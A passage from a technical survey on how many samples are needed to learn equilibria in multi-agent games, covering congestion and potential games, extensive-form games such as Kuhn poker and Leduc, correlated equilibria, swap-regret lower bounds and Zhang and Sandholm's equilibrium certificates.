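The algorithm finds a CCE from about m⁴·H¹⁰·d⁴/ε⁴ samples. When other players change their policies, the values a player is trying to fit also change, so the algorithm, like SPoCMAR, gathers fresh data each time with a stored collection of past policies. The number of rounds and the amount of data per round both grow as 1/ε², which gives the 1/ε⁴ factor. On the track, where d = 25, the bound is about 4 × 10¹⁹, so linear features help only when d is far smaller than the number of states.

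Congestion games best show how structure can reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose ten drivers each choose a route through a network of 20 roads, and each road's payoff depends on how many drivers use it. A driver may have up to 2²⁰ routes, or about a million. But if the others' choices are fixed, a route's average payoff is the sum of the average payoffs of its roads, so the driver has only 20 numbers to learn. Congestion games also have a potential function, and Cui and colleagues adapt Nash-CA to them. With m players and F roads, it finds an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium in about m²·F²/ε³ samples, or 40 million in this example for ε = 0.1.

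### A measure for general classes

For a single agent, the decision-estimation coefficient nearly determines how many samples are needed to learn in any class of problems. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) introduced this coefficient, and *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Foster, Foster and colleagues, 2023) extended it to several players under one central learner. The learner knows a class 𝓜 of possible games that contains the true one.

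Let h^M(π) be the sum over players of what each could gain by deviating from π in game M, which is zero at an equilibrium. Let M(π) be the distribution of what the players observe when they play π. For a reference game M̄, which serves as the learner's current estimate, one common form of the coefficient is

dec_γ(M̄) = min over p, max over M in 𝓜, of E[ h^M(π) − γ·D²(M(π), M̄(π)) ],

where π is drawn from the distribution p, and D² is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how easily samples distinguish two distributions. The learner chooses p, and an adversary then chooses the true game. The adversary wants players to have large gains from deviating but pays a price γ for every bit of evidence that would expose the estimate as wrong. A small coefficient means that the learner can always find a p that is either close to equilibrium or informative.

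The A coins from the start of the report give a one-player example. Here M̄ is the model in which all coins are fair, and the adversary biases one coin by b. By symmetry, the learner's best p is uniform. The learner almost always misses the biased coin, losing about b, and flips it with probability 1/A, which yields evidence of about b²/A. The adversary maximises b − γb²/A by choosing b = A/(2γ), so the coefficient is about A/(4γ).

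The upper bound on samples follows almost directly from the definition. The adversary could have chosen the true game, so in every round the players' expected gain from deviating is at most the coefficient plus γ times the error of the current estimate. Standard methods keep the total error over T rounds near log|𝓜|, where |𝓜| is the number of games in the class. For the coins, the average gain is therefore at most about A/(4γ) + γ·log|𝓜|/T. The best γ makes this √(A·log|𝓜|/T), so T ≈ A·log|𝓜|/ε² rounds are enough. This matches the A/ε² bound from the direct argument up to the factor log|𝓜|.

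In games with many players, log|𝓜| can be very large. If every payoff in a table can be 0 or 1, it is proportional to the number of payoffs, which is exponential in m. The bound is useful when prior knowledge makes the class small. Foster and colleagues also give conditions under which a learner can avoid this exponential growth.

A large coefficient gives a lower bound because, whatever p the learner chooses, some game looks much like M̄ but leaves players with a lot to gain by deviating. With several players, the upper and lower bounds are further apart than for one agent, and Foster and colleagues prove that no "reasonable" complexity measure can close the gap. They attribute the difference to the fact that a single agent sees samples of the reward it wants to maximise, while players who try a joint policy see their payoffs but not how much they would have gained by deviating. Learning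 an equilibrium is therefore equivalent to a single-agent problem in which the reward is hidden.

### Players who cannot see the state

A potential can also help when players don't observe the state. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies games in which each player receives noisy observations of a private state that only that player's actions affect. The players affect one another only through rewards, as radios do when they share a channel. The rewards at each step have a potential.

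The best policy might depend on everything a player has observed. Jordan and Kamgarpour assume that old information fades, with each new observation multiplying the difference between any two beliefs about the state by at most 1 − ρ. Then a policy that uses only the last w steps of the player's own history changes values by at most 4H²·(1 − ρ)^(w−1). If each player treats that window as the state, the game is almost a Markov potential game.

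All players then learn at once, without communicating or seeing one another's actions. Each player moves only part of the way towards the best reply in each round, to avoid cycles like the one at the crossing. The theorem guarantees that one of the joint policies reached during learning is an ε-Nash equilibrium, but doesn't identify which one.

The number of samples needed is polynomial in the number of players and quasi-polynomial overall, meaning that the exponent grows with the logarithm of quantities such as 1/ε. This number can still be very large. With H = 100, ρ = 1/2 and ε = 1, the window must be about 17 steps long. If each player has two actions and every observation has a probability of at least 1/4 in every state, the theorem's bound on the episodes per round contains a factor of 2¹⁰⁴, or about 2 × 10³¹. The theorem also requires the policies that arise during learning to visit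 the histories that best replies would visit, which nobody can check in advance.

### If the assumption is wrong

People usually know that a game has structure because they know its rules. An engineer who gives every robot the same reward knows that the robots' game has a potential, and a road network is a congestion game because travel times depend on how many drivers use each road. In a Markov game, a potential for the rewards in every state doesn't in general give one for total payoffs, because players may want to steer towards different states. This failure can't occur under Jordan and Kamgarpour's separate dynamics.

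Payoff samples are much weaker evidence that a game has a potential. A normal-form game has one only if the gains to the players who switch add up to zero around every loop of four switches by two players. At the crossing, if both drivers start out waiting, each in turn switches to going and then each in turn switches back to waiting. The gains are 0.2, −0.4, 0.4 and −0.2, which add up to zero. Changing one player's payoff in a single cell of a ten-player potential game with five actions each leaves a game with no potential, but a learner who checks 1,000 cells at random has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing the change.

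When a player's opponents hold their policies fixed, the player faces a fixed environment in any Markov game. So if Nash-CA stops because no player can find a gain, its policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium whether or not the potential Φ exists. The potential only guarantees that the algorithm will stop. In the ten-player example, Φ_max is at most 100, so a run with more than 400 switches at ε = 1 is strong evidence that the game has no potential. If Φ tracks incentives only to within δ, each switch still raises it by at least ε/4 − δ, so the algorithm is guaranteed to stop when δ < ε/4.

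Cui and colleagues' guarantee also degrades gradually. If the linear model can be wrong by up to ν in total over an episode, their algorithm returns an (ε + 4ν)-CCE without needing to know ν. But if ν is unknown, the bound doesn't show how close the output is to a CCE. Searching for profitable deviations is one way to check, but in a game with too many states to list, the search also has to use features. If it uses the same ones as the algorithm, it can miss deviations that those features can't describe.

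Errors are easier to overlook in a mean-field game. A learner can solve the infinite-player game exactly, so that no player gains by deviating there, yet the same policy can have an equilibrium gap of order H with the actual number of players. Only a test with that number of players would reveal the gap.

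## Hidden information and long games

Most of the rates so far assume that every player sees the current state. In poker or a negotiation, each player sees only part of it. Sample-complexity bounds for such games depend on the number of information sets, the groups of positions that a player cannot tell apart.

### Why information sets are the unit

Kuhn poker is a small poker game with a jack, a queen and a king. Player 1 first passes or bets. If player 1 passes and player 2 bets, player 1 must choose again, so player 1 has two possible decisions for each of three cards, or six information sets. Player 2 decides once, after a pass or a bet, and also has six. At each information set, the player either bets (which means calling if there is already a bet) or passes, so a player's strategy is six probabilities.

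Each player has many more complete plans than information sets. Here each has 2⁶ = 64 plans, and a player with 1,000 information sets would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The number of true positions can also be much larger than the number of information sets. If a game deals each player one of 1,000 hands, a player has 1,000 information sets at their first move, but there are about a million pairs of hands. A method that Zhang and Sandholm published in 2021 estimates the whole game, and the number of samples it needs grows with the square of the number of positions. A player who only wants low regret doesn't need to know what the opponent holds, because the average result of each of their own actions is enough, as in V-learning.

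Long games are difficult because information sets multiply with the length of play. The theorems assume perfect recall, so players remember everything they have seen and done, and two different histories never lead to the same information set. In the ball game, where players see the state, a learner has to consider five squares at the tenth step. If the same game is drawn as a tree, a player remembers which of three moves they made in each earlier round and which of at most three things the ball did. That gives up to 9⁹ information sets at the tenth step, or about 387 million.

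### The rate for two-player zero-sum games

Let player 1 have X information sets with A actions in each, and let player 2 have Y with B actions in each. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, prove that about

(XA + YB)/ε² episodes

are enough to find an ε-Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, and that no algorithm can always manage with fewer, up to logarithms and powers of the game's length H. The players learn only by playing, and each sees only their own information sets, actions and rewards.

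*Model-Free Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Partially Observable Markov Games with Perfect Recall* (Kozuno, Munos and colleagues, 2021) gave the best earlier rate, (X²A + Y²B)/ε². If both players have a million information sets and three actions, the old rate is 6 trillion/ε² and the new one is 6 million/ε².

In both algorithms, each player runs a no-regret method against the other, and the players' average strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium because the game is zero-sum. After T episodes, player 1's regret is about X·√(AT) with the old method and √(XAT) with the new one. Dividing each regret by T and setting the result equal to ε gives T ≈ X²A/ε² for the old method and T ≈ XA/ε² for the new one.

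The extra factor of X came from how the player estimates losses. A player's expected loss is a sum over information sets and actions. Each term is the probability that the player's own choices lead to that information set and action, multiplied by a quantity that depends only on chance and the opponent. After an episode, the player estimates these quantities much as Exp3 does, dividing each observed loss by the probability that the player's own choices would lead to it. If that probability was one in 500,000, the loss from a single visit is multiplied by 500,000, so the estimates vary enormously.

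### Balanced exploration

Choosing every action equally often doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that at each of 19 steps a player can quit or continue, and that a player who quits stays in the game but has no more choices. At step 20 there are 20 information sets, one for each step at which the player could have quit and one for never having quit. A player who tosses a fair coin at every step reaches the never-quit set on average once in 2¹⁹ = 524,288 episodes.

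Bai and colleagues instead use a balanced exploration policy. To explore step h, the player chooses each earlier action with a probability proportional to the number of information sets at step h that can follow it. From step h onwards, the player chooses each action with equal probability. In the example with h = 20, quitting at step 1 leads to one information set and continuing leads to 19, so the player continues with probability 19/20. The probability of continuing is 18/19 at step 2 and falls to 1/2 at step 19. These probabilities multiply to 1/20, and the player is equally likely to reach each of the 20 information sets.

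This works in any tree. Each information set and action at step h has a ratio, which is the probability that a strategy μ's own choices lead there divided by the same probability under the balanced policy. For every μ, these ratios sum to exactly A times the number of information sets at step h. The proof works backwards from step h. If an action leads to k of the n step-h information sets that follow the current one, it contributes kA to the sum. The balanced policy chooses that action with probability k/n, and dividing by k/n gives nA for every action, so the sum doesn't depend on how μ divides its choices among them. In the example, the ratio for never quitting is 20 under balanced exploration and 524,288 under fair coins.

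One of Bai and colleagues' two algorithms, Balanced OMD (online mirror descent), uses the balanced policy in its updates but never plays it. It adds a small multiple of the balanced probabilities to the divisors in the loss estimates, so that a rare visit can't count too heavily. It also uses these probabilities to measure how far the strategy has moved, which helps set the size of each update. The other, Balanced CFR, is a version of counterfactual regret minimisation, a family of methods for poker that runs a separate no-regret learner in every information set. In each round it plays H episodes for each player, and in the h-th it follows the balanced policy up to step h and the current strategy after that.

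To compute the balanced policy, a player must know in advance which information sets can follow which actions, but not the probabilities or rewards. Bai and colleagues consider this a mild requirement because a player can get this information in one pass through the tree. The algorithm of Kozuno and colleagues doesn't need it. *Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2022) shows that a learner can do without it and still have a sample complexity linear in X. The paper's Adaptive FTRL algorithm estimates how likely each information set is from the episodes it plays. Its sample complexity is larger by a factor of H than that of Balanced FTRL, which is given the tree in advance.

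The table leaves out constants and logarithms. When information sets have different numbers of actions, XA stands for the total number of actions across all of player 1's information sets, and YB stands for the same total for player 2. The example has 1,000 information sets and two actions per player, ten steps, and ε = 0.1.

| Result | Episodes | Tree known in advance? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
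| Kozuno and colleagues | H²·(X²A + Y²B)/ε² | no | 40 billion |
| Balanced OMD, Bai and colleagues | H³·(XA + YB)/ε² | yes | 400 million |
| Adaptive FTRL, Fiegel and colleagues | H²·(XA + YB)/ε² | no | 40 million |
| Balanced FTRL, Fiegel and colleagues | H·(XA + YB)/ε² | yes | 4 million |
| Lower bound, action counts may vary | H·(XA + YB)/ε² | – | 4 million |
| Lower bound, fixed action counts | (XA + YB)/ε² | – | 400,000 |

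These differences are in the theoretical guarantees. Fiegel and colleagues compared their two algorithms with Balanced OMD and Kozuno's method in experiments, and all four performed about equally well.

### A bandit with billions of arms

The lower bounds come from the problem of finding a biased coin. When the number of actions is fixed, Fiegel and colleagues hide a sequence of H actions, with A choices at each step and a reward only at the end. Each of the A^H possible sequences acts as a coin, and finding the one that is better by ε takes on the order of A^H/ε² episodes.

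With A = 3 actions and H = 20 steps, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, action sequences. At ε = 0.05, A^H/ε² is about 1.4 trillion episodes, which would take about 16 days at a million episodes per second. With 30 steps, it would take about 2,600 years.

This agrees with the count of information sets. A player who remembers their own actions has 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3¹⁹ information sets, about 1.74 billion. Multiplying by the three actions gives 5.2 billion, 1.5 times the number of sequences. So the sample complexity is linear in the size of the tree, which is exponential in H.

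The opponent in this construction does nothing, and in the version that Bai and colleagues use to bound regret, it has only one action. The bound would also hold for a single agent in a tree of the same size, so it doesn't depend on bluffing or any other strategic use of hidden information.

Even a one-step game can be hard to learn, as another example mentioned by Bai and colleagues shows. Chance deals the player one of X cards, each with its own A coins. Learning about one card's coins doesn't help with another's, and each card turns up in only one episode out of X. Finding the best coin for a typical card takes A/ε² episodes with that card, so the total is XA/ε². With 1,000 cards, two coins per card and ε = 0.05, that is 800,000 episodes.

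The extra factor of H in the bound for varying action counts comes from a game in which only the first choice matters. The player picks one of K actions and then receives the same reward H times. The total payoff can be as large as H, so a loss of ε corresponds to a bias of only ε/H in the reward, and finding the best action takes about K·H²/ε² episodes. The later steps have one action each, so the tree contains K·H actions, and the bound is H times the number of actions, divided by ε².

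Fiegel and colleagues also prove their bounds for algorithms that must succeed with probability 1 − δ, which adds a factor of log(1/(4δ)), or about 3.2 for δ = 0.01. Bai and colleagues' bounds concern the average gap.

### Kuhn poker

In Kuhn poker, XA + YB = 6·2 + 6·2 = 24, so the rate is 24/ε². At ε = 0.01 this gives 240,000 episodes, up to constants, logarithms and powers of H. A hand has at most three moves, so H = 3. The factor of H in Balanced FTRL's rate raises the figure to 720,000, and the factor of H³ in Balanced OMD's rate raises it to 6.5 million. For a 1 per cent chance of failure, the logarithm in Balanced OMD's theorem multiplies the 6.5 million by about ten.

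The theorems scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1. In Kuhn poker a player can win or lose up to two coins, a range of four, so ε = 0.01 corresponds to 0.04 coins a hand. At equilibrium, player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a coin (about 0.056) per hand. The 240,000 hands would therefore leave an error nearly as large as the advantage of acting second. Reducing that error to 0.004 coins would take 24 million hands.

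The lower bound of 240,000 applies only to the hardest games with these counts, and Kuhn poker may be easier. Someone who knows the rules needs no samples, because they can calculate the equilibrium directly. In some games, a learner can also prove that it has an equilibrium without visiting the whole tree. For full-size poker, the same formula gives more episodes than any computer could play.

### Many players

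With more than two players, the same algorithms learn a coarse correlated equilibrium. Bai and colleagues show that if all players run Balanced OMD, about H³·max XᵢAᵢ/ε² episodes are enough, where Xᵢ and Aᵢ are the numbers of player i's information sets and actions. As in normal-form games, the players follow the equilibrium by picking a past episode at random and playing the policies they used in it, and extra players increase the number of episodes by only a logarithmic factor.

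In a game tree, however, players who see each other's moves have more information sets when there are more opponents. If ten players each make one public choice between two actions, a player who has seen all ten choices must distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 histories after a single round. So the formula can still grow exponentially with the number of players through Xᵢ, even though it contains no product of action counts.

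A stricter goal is the extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE), in which the umpire privately recommends an action each time a player reaches an information set. A player who disobeys hears no further recommendations. Song, Mei and Bai (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, give the first algorithm that provably learns an EFCE from repeated play with a bounded number of samples. They extend the idea to players who may disobey K times before the recommendations stop, and need about

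max Xᵢ·Aᵢ^(K+1)/ε² episodes,

where K is at most H and K = 1 is the ordinary EFCE. Suppose each player has six information sets and two actions, as in Kuhn poker, and ε = 0.01. Ignoring powers of H, this is 120,000 episodes for the coarse equilibrium, 240,000 for an EFCE and 480,000 for K = 2.

The exponent is larger because the learner must also account for players who have already disobeyed. At K = 1, a player who ignores one recommendation receives no more, and the learner must ensure that no way of continuing is profitable. At higher K, the player remembers every recommendation heard so far, and the learner must check each possible record separately. The sample complexity remains linear in Xᵢ, which Song and colleagues note is the best possible.

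### Swap regret in game trees

An umpire could also tell each player a plan for the whole tree before the game begins, such as "bet with the king, pass with the queen, and call only with the king". If no player gains by switching to another plan after hearing theirs, this is a normal-form correlated equilibrium. This condition is harder to satisfy than an EFCE's, because each player learns what the umpire would recommend in situations that haven't arisen, which can give clues about the other players' plans.

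Players reach such an equilibrium if each has low swap regret over complete plans. An old method by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour treats the N plans as arms and needs about N/ε² rounds, but N is exponential in the size of the tree. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (2023) and simultaneous work by Binghui Peng and Aviad Rubinstein reduced this to (log N)^(1/ε), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Since log N is at most about the tree's number of leaves, L, the number of rounds is polynomial in L for any fixed ε. But at ε = 0.1 the exponent is about ten, so for a tree with 1,000 leaves the bound is about 10³⁰ rounds.

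Could a better algorithm make the number of rounds polynomial in both L and 1/ε, as it is for an EFCE? Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games*, prove that none can. Against a suitable opponent, any learner needs at least

exp( Ω( min{ L^(1/14), ε^(−1/6) } ) ) rounds

to bring its average swap regret down to ε. The bound holds for learners with unlimited computing power, and the opponent can fix all its moves before play starts.

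The proof uses a tree with three moves. The learner picks one of d branches, the opponent picks one of n questions, and the learner answers yes or no. A complete plan is a choice of branch and a list of n answers, so each branch has 2ⁿ plans but only 2n leaves. The opponent sets the learner's payoff to the share of its answers that match a hidden plan minus the share that don't, and the hidden plan changes over time. The learner gets 1 for playing the hidden plan and roughly 0 for playing an unrelated one.

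Random plans are almost always unrelated. With n = 10,000 questions, one branch can hold about 10⁴² random plans before the chance that any two agree on more than 60 per cent of the answers reaches 1 per cent. The tree therefore behaves like a normal-form game with a very large number of separate actions. The learner can't prepare for a plan before the opponent first uses it, because the opponent drew it at random.

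An earlier lower bound for normal-form games now applies. If the learner has M actions and plays T < M/4 rounds, the opponent can keep the learner's average swap regret above a constant times 1/(log T)⁶. To get below ε, the learner must either play on the order of M rounds, which is exponential in a power of L, or play enough rounds that log T is at least of order ε^(−1/6). These two conditions give the two terms in the bound of Daskalakis and colleagues.

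The bound rules out a polynomial rate but is weak for trees of practical size. If the hidden constant is 1, the bound is only about 22,000 rounds at ε = 10⁻⁶, far below the 10¹² of an ordinary 1/ε² rate. It exceeds 1/ε² only when ε is below about 10⁻¹⁰ and the tree has more than 10²³ leaves.

The lower bound also concerns learning against an opponent who may do anything. Players who cooperate to compute an equilibrium might find one by another method. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) restate the lower bound in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* and list the complexity of computing a normal-form correlated equilibrium of a game tree as an open problem.

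They do settle a related case. In the copying game from the Nash lower bound, with one player in place of each group, player 1 chooses a point x in a d-dimensional cube to match player 2's point, and player 2 tries to match f(x). In a correlated equilibrium, each point recommended to player 1 must be the average of player 2's points given that recommendation, and each of player 2's points must be an average of values of f. The points recommended to player 1 therefore form what Anagnostides and colleagues call a fixed set, a finite set in which every point is an average of values of f at points in the set.

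A fixed set is easier to find than a fixed point if the set may be large. Applying f repeatedly from any starting point gives a list of k points. This list and the list of their images differ in only one entry each, so the set is fixed up to an error of order 1/k. This method no longer works if the equilibrium may mix only polynomially many profiles in d and the accuracy is fine enough relative to that number. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that any randomised algorithm then needs 2^Ω(d/log d) payoff queries. So even with two players, finding a correlated equilibrium can take exponentially many samples when the players' strategy sets are complex enough.

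### Hidden states

A game tree gives every history its own position, so a game with few states can have an enormous tree. A partially observable Markov game describes such a game more compactly. It has S states, as in an ordinary Markov game, but the players don't observe them. At each step, every player receives a private observation whose distribution depends on the state.

A game with a compact description can still take many episodes to learn. Liu, Szepesvári and Jin (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games*, note that the worst case is exponential in the episode length H even for a single player. In the standard example, from *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, the learner must find a secret sequence of actions, with A actions available at each step. The example needs only two states per step, on the secret path or off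 it, but finding the sequence takes on the order of A^H/ε² episodes because both states look the same. The game tree for this problem has on the order of A^H information sets and actions, so its size measured in information sets is also exponential in H.

Even a weak signal can remove the exponential growth in episodes with game length. Suppose a light turns green after each action with probability 0.6 if the player is still on the path and 0.4 if not. Detecting this difference takes on the order of 100 episodes, so the player can test each action at step 1, keep the right one, and move on to step 2. With two actions and 20 steps, this takes about 20 × 2 × 100 = 4,000 episodes, up to constants and logarithms. Without the light, it takes about 400 million at ε = 0.05.

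Liu and colleagues turn this into a general condition called weakly revealing. It concerns the matrix that lists the probability of every joint observation in every state. The S-th largest singular value of this matrix must be at least some α > 0 at every step, which means that two different mixtures of states never produce the same distribution of observations. For the light, this singular value is 0.2, and it would be 0 if the light were green half the time in both states.

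The players' observations need to be revealing only when combined. In Kuhn poker, neither player's card alone identifies the deal, but the two cards together do. Liu and colleagues show that every game tree with perfect recall can be written as a partially observable Markov game with α = 1.

Under this condition, an algorithm that controls all the players in training can learn Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria from a polynomial number of samples. It keeps every model of the game that fits the data almost as well as the best one, chooses the model and equilibrium with the highest predicted payoffs for the players, plays that equilibrium, and uses the new data to discard models. The number of samples needed grows with the number of joint actions, so the guarantee is useful only for a few players. Liu and colleagues add that every algorithm then known to have a proven guarantee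 for a large class of such problems took more than polynomial computing time, even for one player. They leave faster algorithms to future work.

In training, one algorithm controls all the players and sees their joint observations. A learner facing an opponent it doesn't control sees only its own observations, and Liu and colleagues prove that learning to do well is then hard again, even in revealing games. If the learner can watch a replay from the opponent's point of view after each episode, its regret against its best guaranteed payoff grows more slowly than the number of episodes. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) also ties sample-efficient learning with hidden states to observability conditions. Jordan and Kamgarpour instead assume that old information fades, but their bound is quasi-polynomial.

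## How much of a game must be explored

The rate of about (XA + YB)/ε² episodes for two-player zero-sum game trees is a worst case that grows with the number of information sets in the whole tree. In a particular game, a learner may need far fewer episodes if it can prove, from the part of the tree it has seen, that its strategies form an equilibrium whatever the rest contains. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, work out when such proofs exist, how large they must be, and how to search for them.

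### Proving an equilibrium from part of the tree

Take a zero-sum game in which player 1's payoff lies between 0 and 1. Player 1 goes left or right. After left, player 2 can end the game with player 1 getting 0.6 or 0.9. After right, player 2 can end it at 0.2 or enter an unexplored branch with a million positions. Suppose player 1 goes left, and player 2 would choose 0.6 after left and 0.2 after right. Player 1 would get only 0.2 by switching alone, and player 2 could change the payoff only by raising it to 0.9. Play enters the unexplored branch only if both switch, so this is an exact equilibrium whatever the branch contains.

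Suppose player 1 also has a third move, which leads to another unexplored branch. The payoffs in this branch matter because player 1 can enter it alone. If we know from the rules that nobody can earn more than 0.65 there, player 1 can gain at most 0.05 by trying it, and the profile is still a 0.05-equilibrium.

A certificate is the general form of this argument. It consists of an explored part of the tree, a lower and an upper bound on each player's payoff in every unexplored branch, and a strategy profile π. Let lowᵢ(π) be player i's payoff when all the branches count at their lower bounds. Let highᵢ(π₋ᵢ) be the most that player i could get by deviating if all the branches counted at their upper bounds. The certificate proves that π is an ε-equilibrium if, for every player i,

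highᵢ(π₋ᵢ) − lowᵢ(π) ≤ ε

Player i's true payoff under π is at least lowᵢ(π), and the true payoff of their best deviation is at most highᵢ(π₋ᵢ), so no player can gain more than ε by deviating. Checking this takes time proportional to the size of the certificate, however large the rest of the game. The bounds often come from the rules. For example, a player with three steps left in the ball game can earn between 0 and 3 more.

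### Games with small certificates

A certificate needs no bounds on the unexplored part of the game if the explored part contains every position that a single player can reach by deviating from equilibrium play. The size of a certificate therefore depends largely on how many such positions there are.

In a two-player zero-sum game where players alternate, see everything and face no chance events, only a small share of the leaves must be explored. Suppose each player makes ten moves with two options each, so the tree has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves. Player 1 can reach 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves against a fixed plan of player 2, and player 2 can reach as many against a fixed plan of player 1. The two sets share one leaf, so exploring 2,047 leaves is enough. In a tree of this kind with N leaves, the number is about 2√N. Alpha-beta search, the classic method of chess programs, explores about this many if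 it always tries the best move first.

Normal-form games also have small certificates for approximate equilibria. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed in 2003 that every two-player game has an ε-equilibrium in which each player randomises over about (log A)/ε² of their A actions. The certificate needs only the rows and columns of those actions, which contain about √N·(log N)/ε² of the table's N cells. With a million actions each and ε = 0.1, that is about 0.3 per cent of the table, ignoring constants. With a thousand actions each, it is nearly the whole table. A certificate for an exact equilibrium may need every cell, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the only equilibrium uses every action.

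Zhang and Sandholm extend this result to game trees in which players learn little during play. Let D be the largest number of endings a player can tell apart that can follow from one complete plan, so D = 1 for a player who learns nothing. The certificate's size is about √N·(D²/ε²)·log N, which is smaller than the tree only if D is below about the fourth root of N.

### Matching pennies with a memory

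Open games and one-shot games both have certificates of about √N nodes, but some games in between need far more. Zhang and Sandholm show this with a version of matching pennies. In each of T rounds, both players choose heads or tails, and player 2 wins 1/T of a point if the coins match. After each round, player 2 learns what player 1 chose, but player 1 never learns what player 2 chose. The tree has N = 2^(2T) leaves, and any ε-certificate needs at least on the order of N^(1−O(ε)) nodes, which is nearly the whole tree when ε is small.

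If player 2 learned nothing until the end, player 1 could safely choose from a short list of sequences. But a player 2 who remembers the earlier rounds can work out which sequence is in use. Suppose there are ten rounds and player 1 picks one of 100 sequences at random, a choice with log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of randomness. In a round where player 1 plays heads with probability p, given the earlier rounds, player 2 can limit the chance of losing to the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is at most half the number of random bits in that round. Player 2 therefore loses at most 3.3 of the ten rounds on average and wins at least 6.7, when five would be fair. To be safe, player 1 has to use almost all 1,024 sequences almost equally often. Since player 2 can answer with any sequence, player 2 can reach nearly every leaf by deviating alone.

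Counting bits also gives a figure for the certificate. In an ε-certificate, player 2's most favourable payoff is at most 1/2 + 2ε: it is within ε of what the profile gives, and the profile gives at most ε more than 1/2, because player 1 could toss fair coins instead. With ten rounds, this has two consequences:

- Player 2 must lose at least 10·(1/2 − 2ε) rounds on average, so player 1's sequence contains at least 10 − 40ε bits.
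- If player 2 tosses fair coins, play can leave the explored part with at most 40ε rounds to go on average, because the bounds count each missing round as a full win when it is worth half a win.

Player 2's coins add ten bits, and each missing round removes at most two. The point where play stops in the certificate therefore contains at least 20 − 120ε bits, so the certificate has at least 2^(20−120ε) end points. For ε = 0.01 that is about 456,000, or 44 per cent of the 1,048,576 leaves, and for ε = 0 it is all of them. The cruder formula in Zhang and Sandholm's appendix, 2^(2T(1−16ε)−2), gives about 28,500 for ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.05 the bit count guarantees only 16,384 end points, or 1.6 per cent, so the result is strong only when the learner wants high accuracy.

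### Finding a certificate

Even when a small certificate exists, a learner may have to explore many more cells to find it. In a two-player general-sum game with A actions each, a certificate needs on the order of A·(log A)/ε² cells, but the communication bound of Göös and Rubinstein implies that finding an approximate equilibrium requires examining close to all A² cells.

In an example from Zhang and Sandholm, player 1 enters a string of n bits, one at a time. If the string matches a secret target, player 1 wins, and otherwise player 2 decides who wins. With n = 20, a certificate needs only the 41 nodes on and next to the path to the target, but a learner who doesn't know the target has to try about half a million strings on average. In games with hidden information, finding a certificate within a logarithmic factor of the smallest is NP-hard even when the whole tree is known.

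Their algorithm for zero-sum games starts with only the root explored. It solves the explored part of the game twice, once with each unexplored branch at its best value for player 1 and once with each at its best value for player 2. The first solution gives an optimistic strategy for player 1, and the second gives one for player 2. The algorithm then expands every unexplored branch that can be reached when the players use these strategies, and repeats. When no unexplored branch can be reached, it has an exact certificate.

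Zhang and Sandholm tried this on small benchmark games. In Goofspiel, players bid numbered cards for prizes and learn who won each round but not what the others bid. In the open version, player 2 sees player 1's bid before bidding. Leduc is a small form of poker, here with unlimited raises. The table gives the share of the game tree's nodes that the algorithm expanded, and the share left after removing nodes the proof didn't need. All the certificates are exact.

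| Game | Nodes in the tree | Expanded | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, open, 4 cards | 2,229 | 12.3% | 6.3% |
| Goofspiel, open, 6 cards | 2,006,323 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 2,229 | 27.5% | 13.2% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 2,006,323 | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| Goofspiel, random prize order, 3 cards | 1,066 | 29.0% | 20.1% |
| Goofspiel, random prize order, 5 cards | 8,530,656 | 21.7% | 16.3% |
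| Leduc, 5 ranks | 197,736 | 13.3% | 6.5% |
| Leduc, 13 ranks | 3,578,472 | 9.4% | 3.0% |

The Leduc trees are infinite, and the table counts only nodes with at most 12 raises in a row. The algorithm never explored past that limit, so it solved an infinite game exactly.

The percentages overstate the savings. From four cards to six, the ordinary Goofspiel tree grows 900-fold and the number of expanded nodes grows about 435-fold, roughly as N^0.89. Only the open version comes close to √N. In games with hidden information, exploring a tenth of the tree is a useful saving at two million nodes but doesn't help much at 10¹⁵.

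In these experiments, the simulator could jump to any node and give the exact probabilities of chance events. *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) drops both assumptions. The learner can only play the game from the start. To allow for sampling error, it widens the payoff bounds at each chance event by an amount proportional to 1/√t after t visits. The guarantee depends on the size of the explored part, not the full game. If C is the number of chance events explored so far, the provable gap after T playthroughs is at most about C·√(M/T), where M grows only logarithmically with T. A learner whose bounds must become more reliable over time can't do much better, because even with two actions the provable gap can't shrink faster than √(log T/T).

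In a Goofspiel game with 54,421 nodes and a Leduc game with 166,366, every method tested reached a nontrivial certificate in fewer playthroughs than the tree has nodes. A certificate is nontrivial if its provable gap is smaller than the full range of payoffs, which is a weak requirement.

### Play outside the certificate

Zhang and Sandholm show in their first paper that a profile with an ε-certificate remains an ε-equilibrium however the players act at information sets outside the certificate. In 13-rank Leduc, a certificate for an exact equilibrium contains 4.8 per cent of the information sets. A player could fold good hands or raise with bad ones at the other 95 per cent, and the pair of strategies would still be an exact equilibrium.

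If a certificate for a two-player game contains every position that can be reached when only one player deviates from the prescribed strategies, a player who follows the prescribed strategy never leaves the certificate, whatever the opponent does. The arbitrary part of the strategy, outside the certificate, matters only if the player makes a mistake or takes over a game that someone else began.

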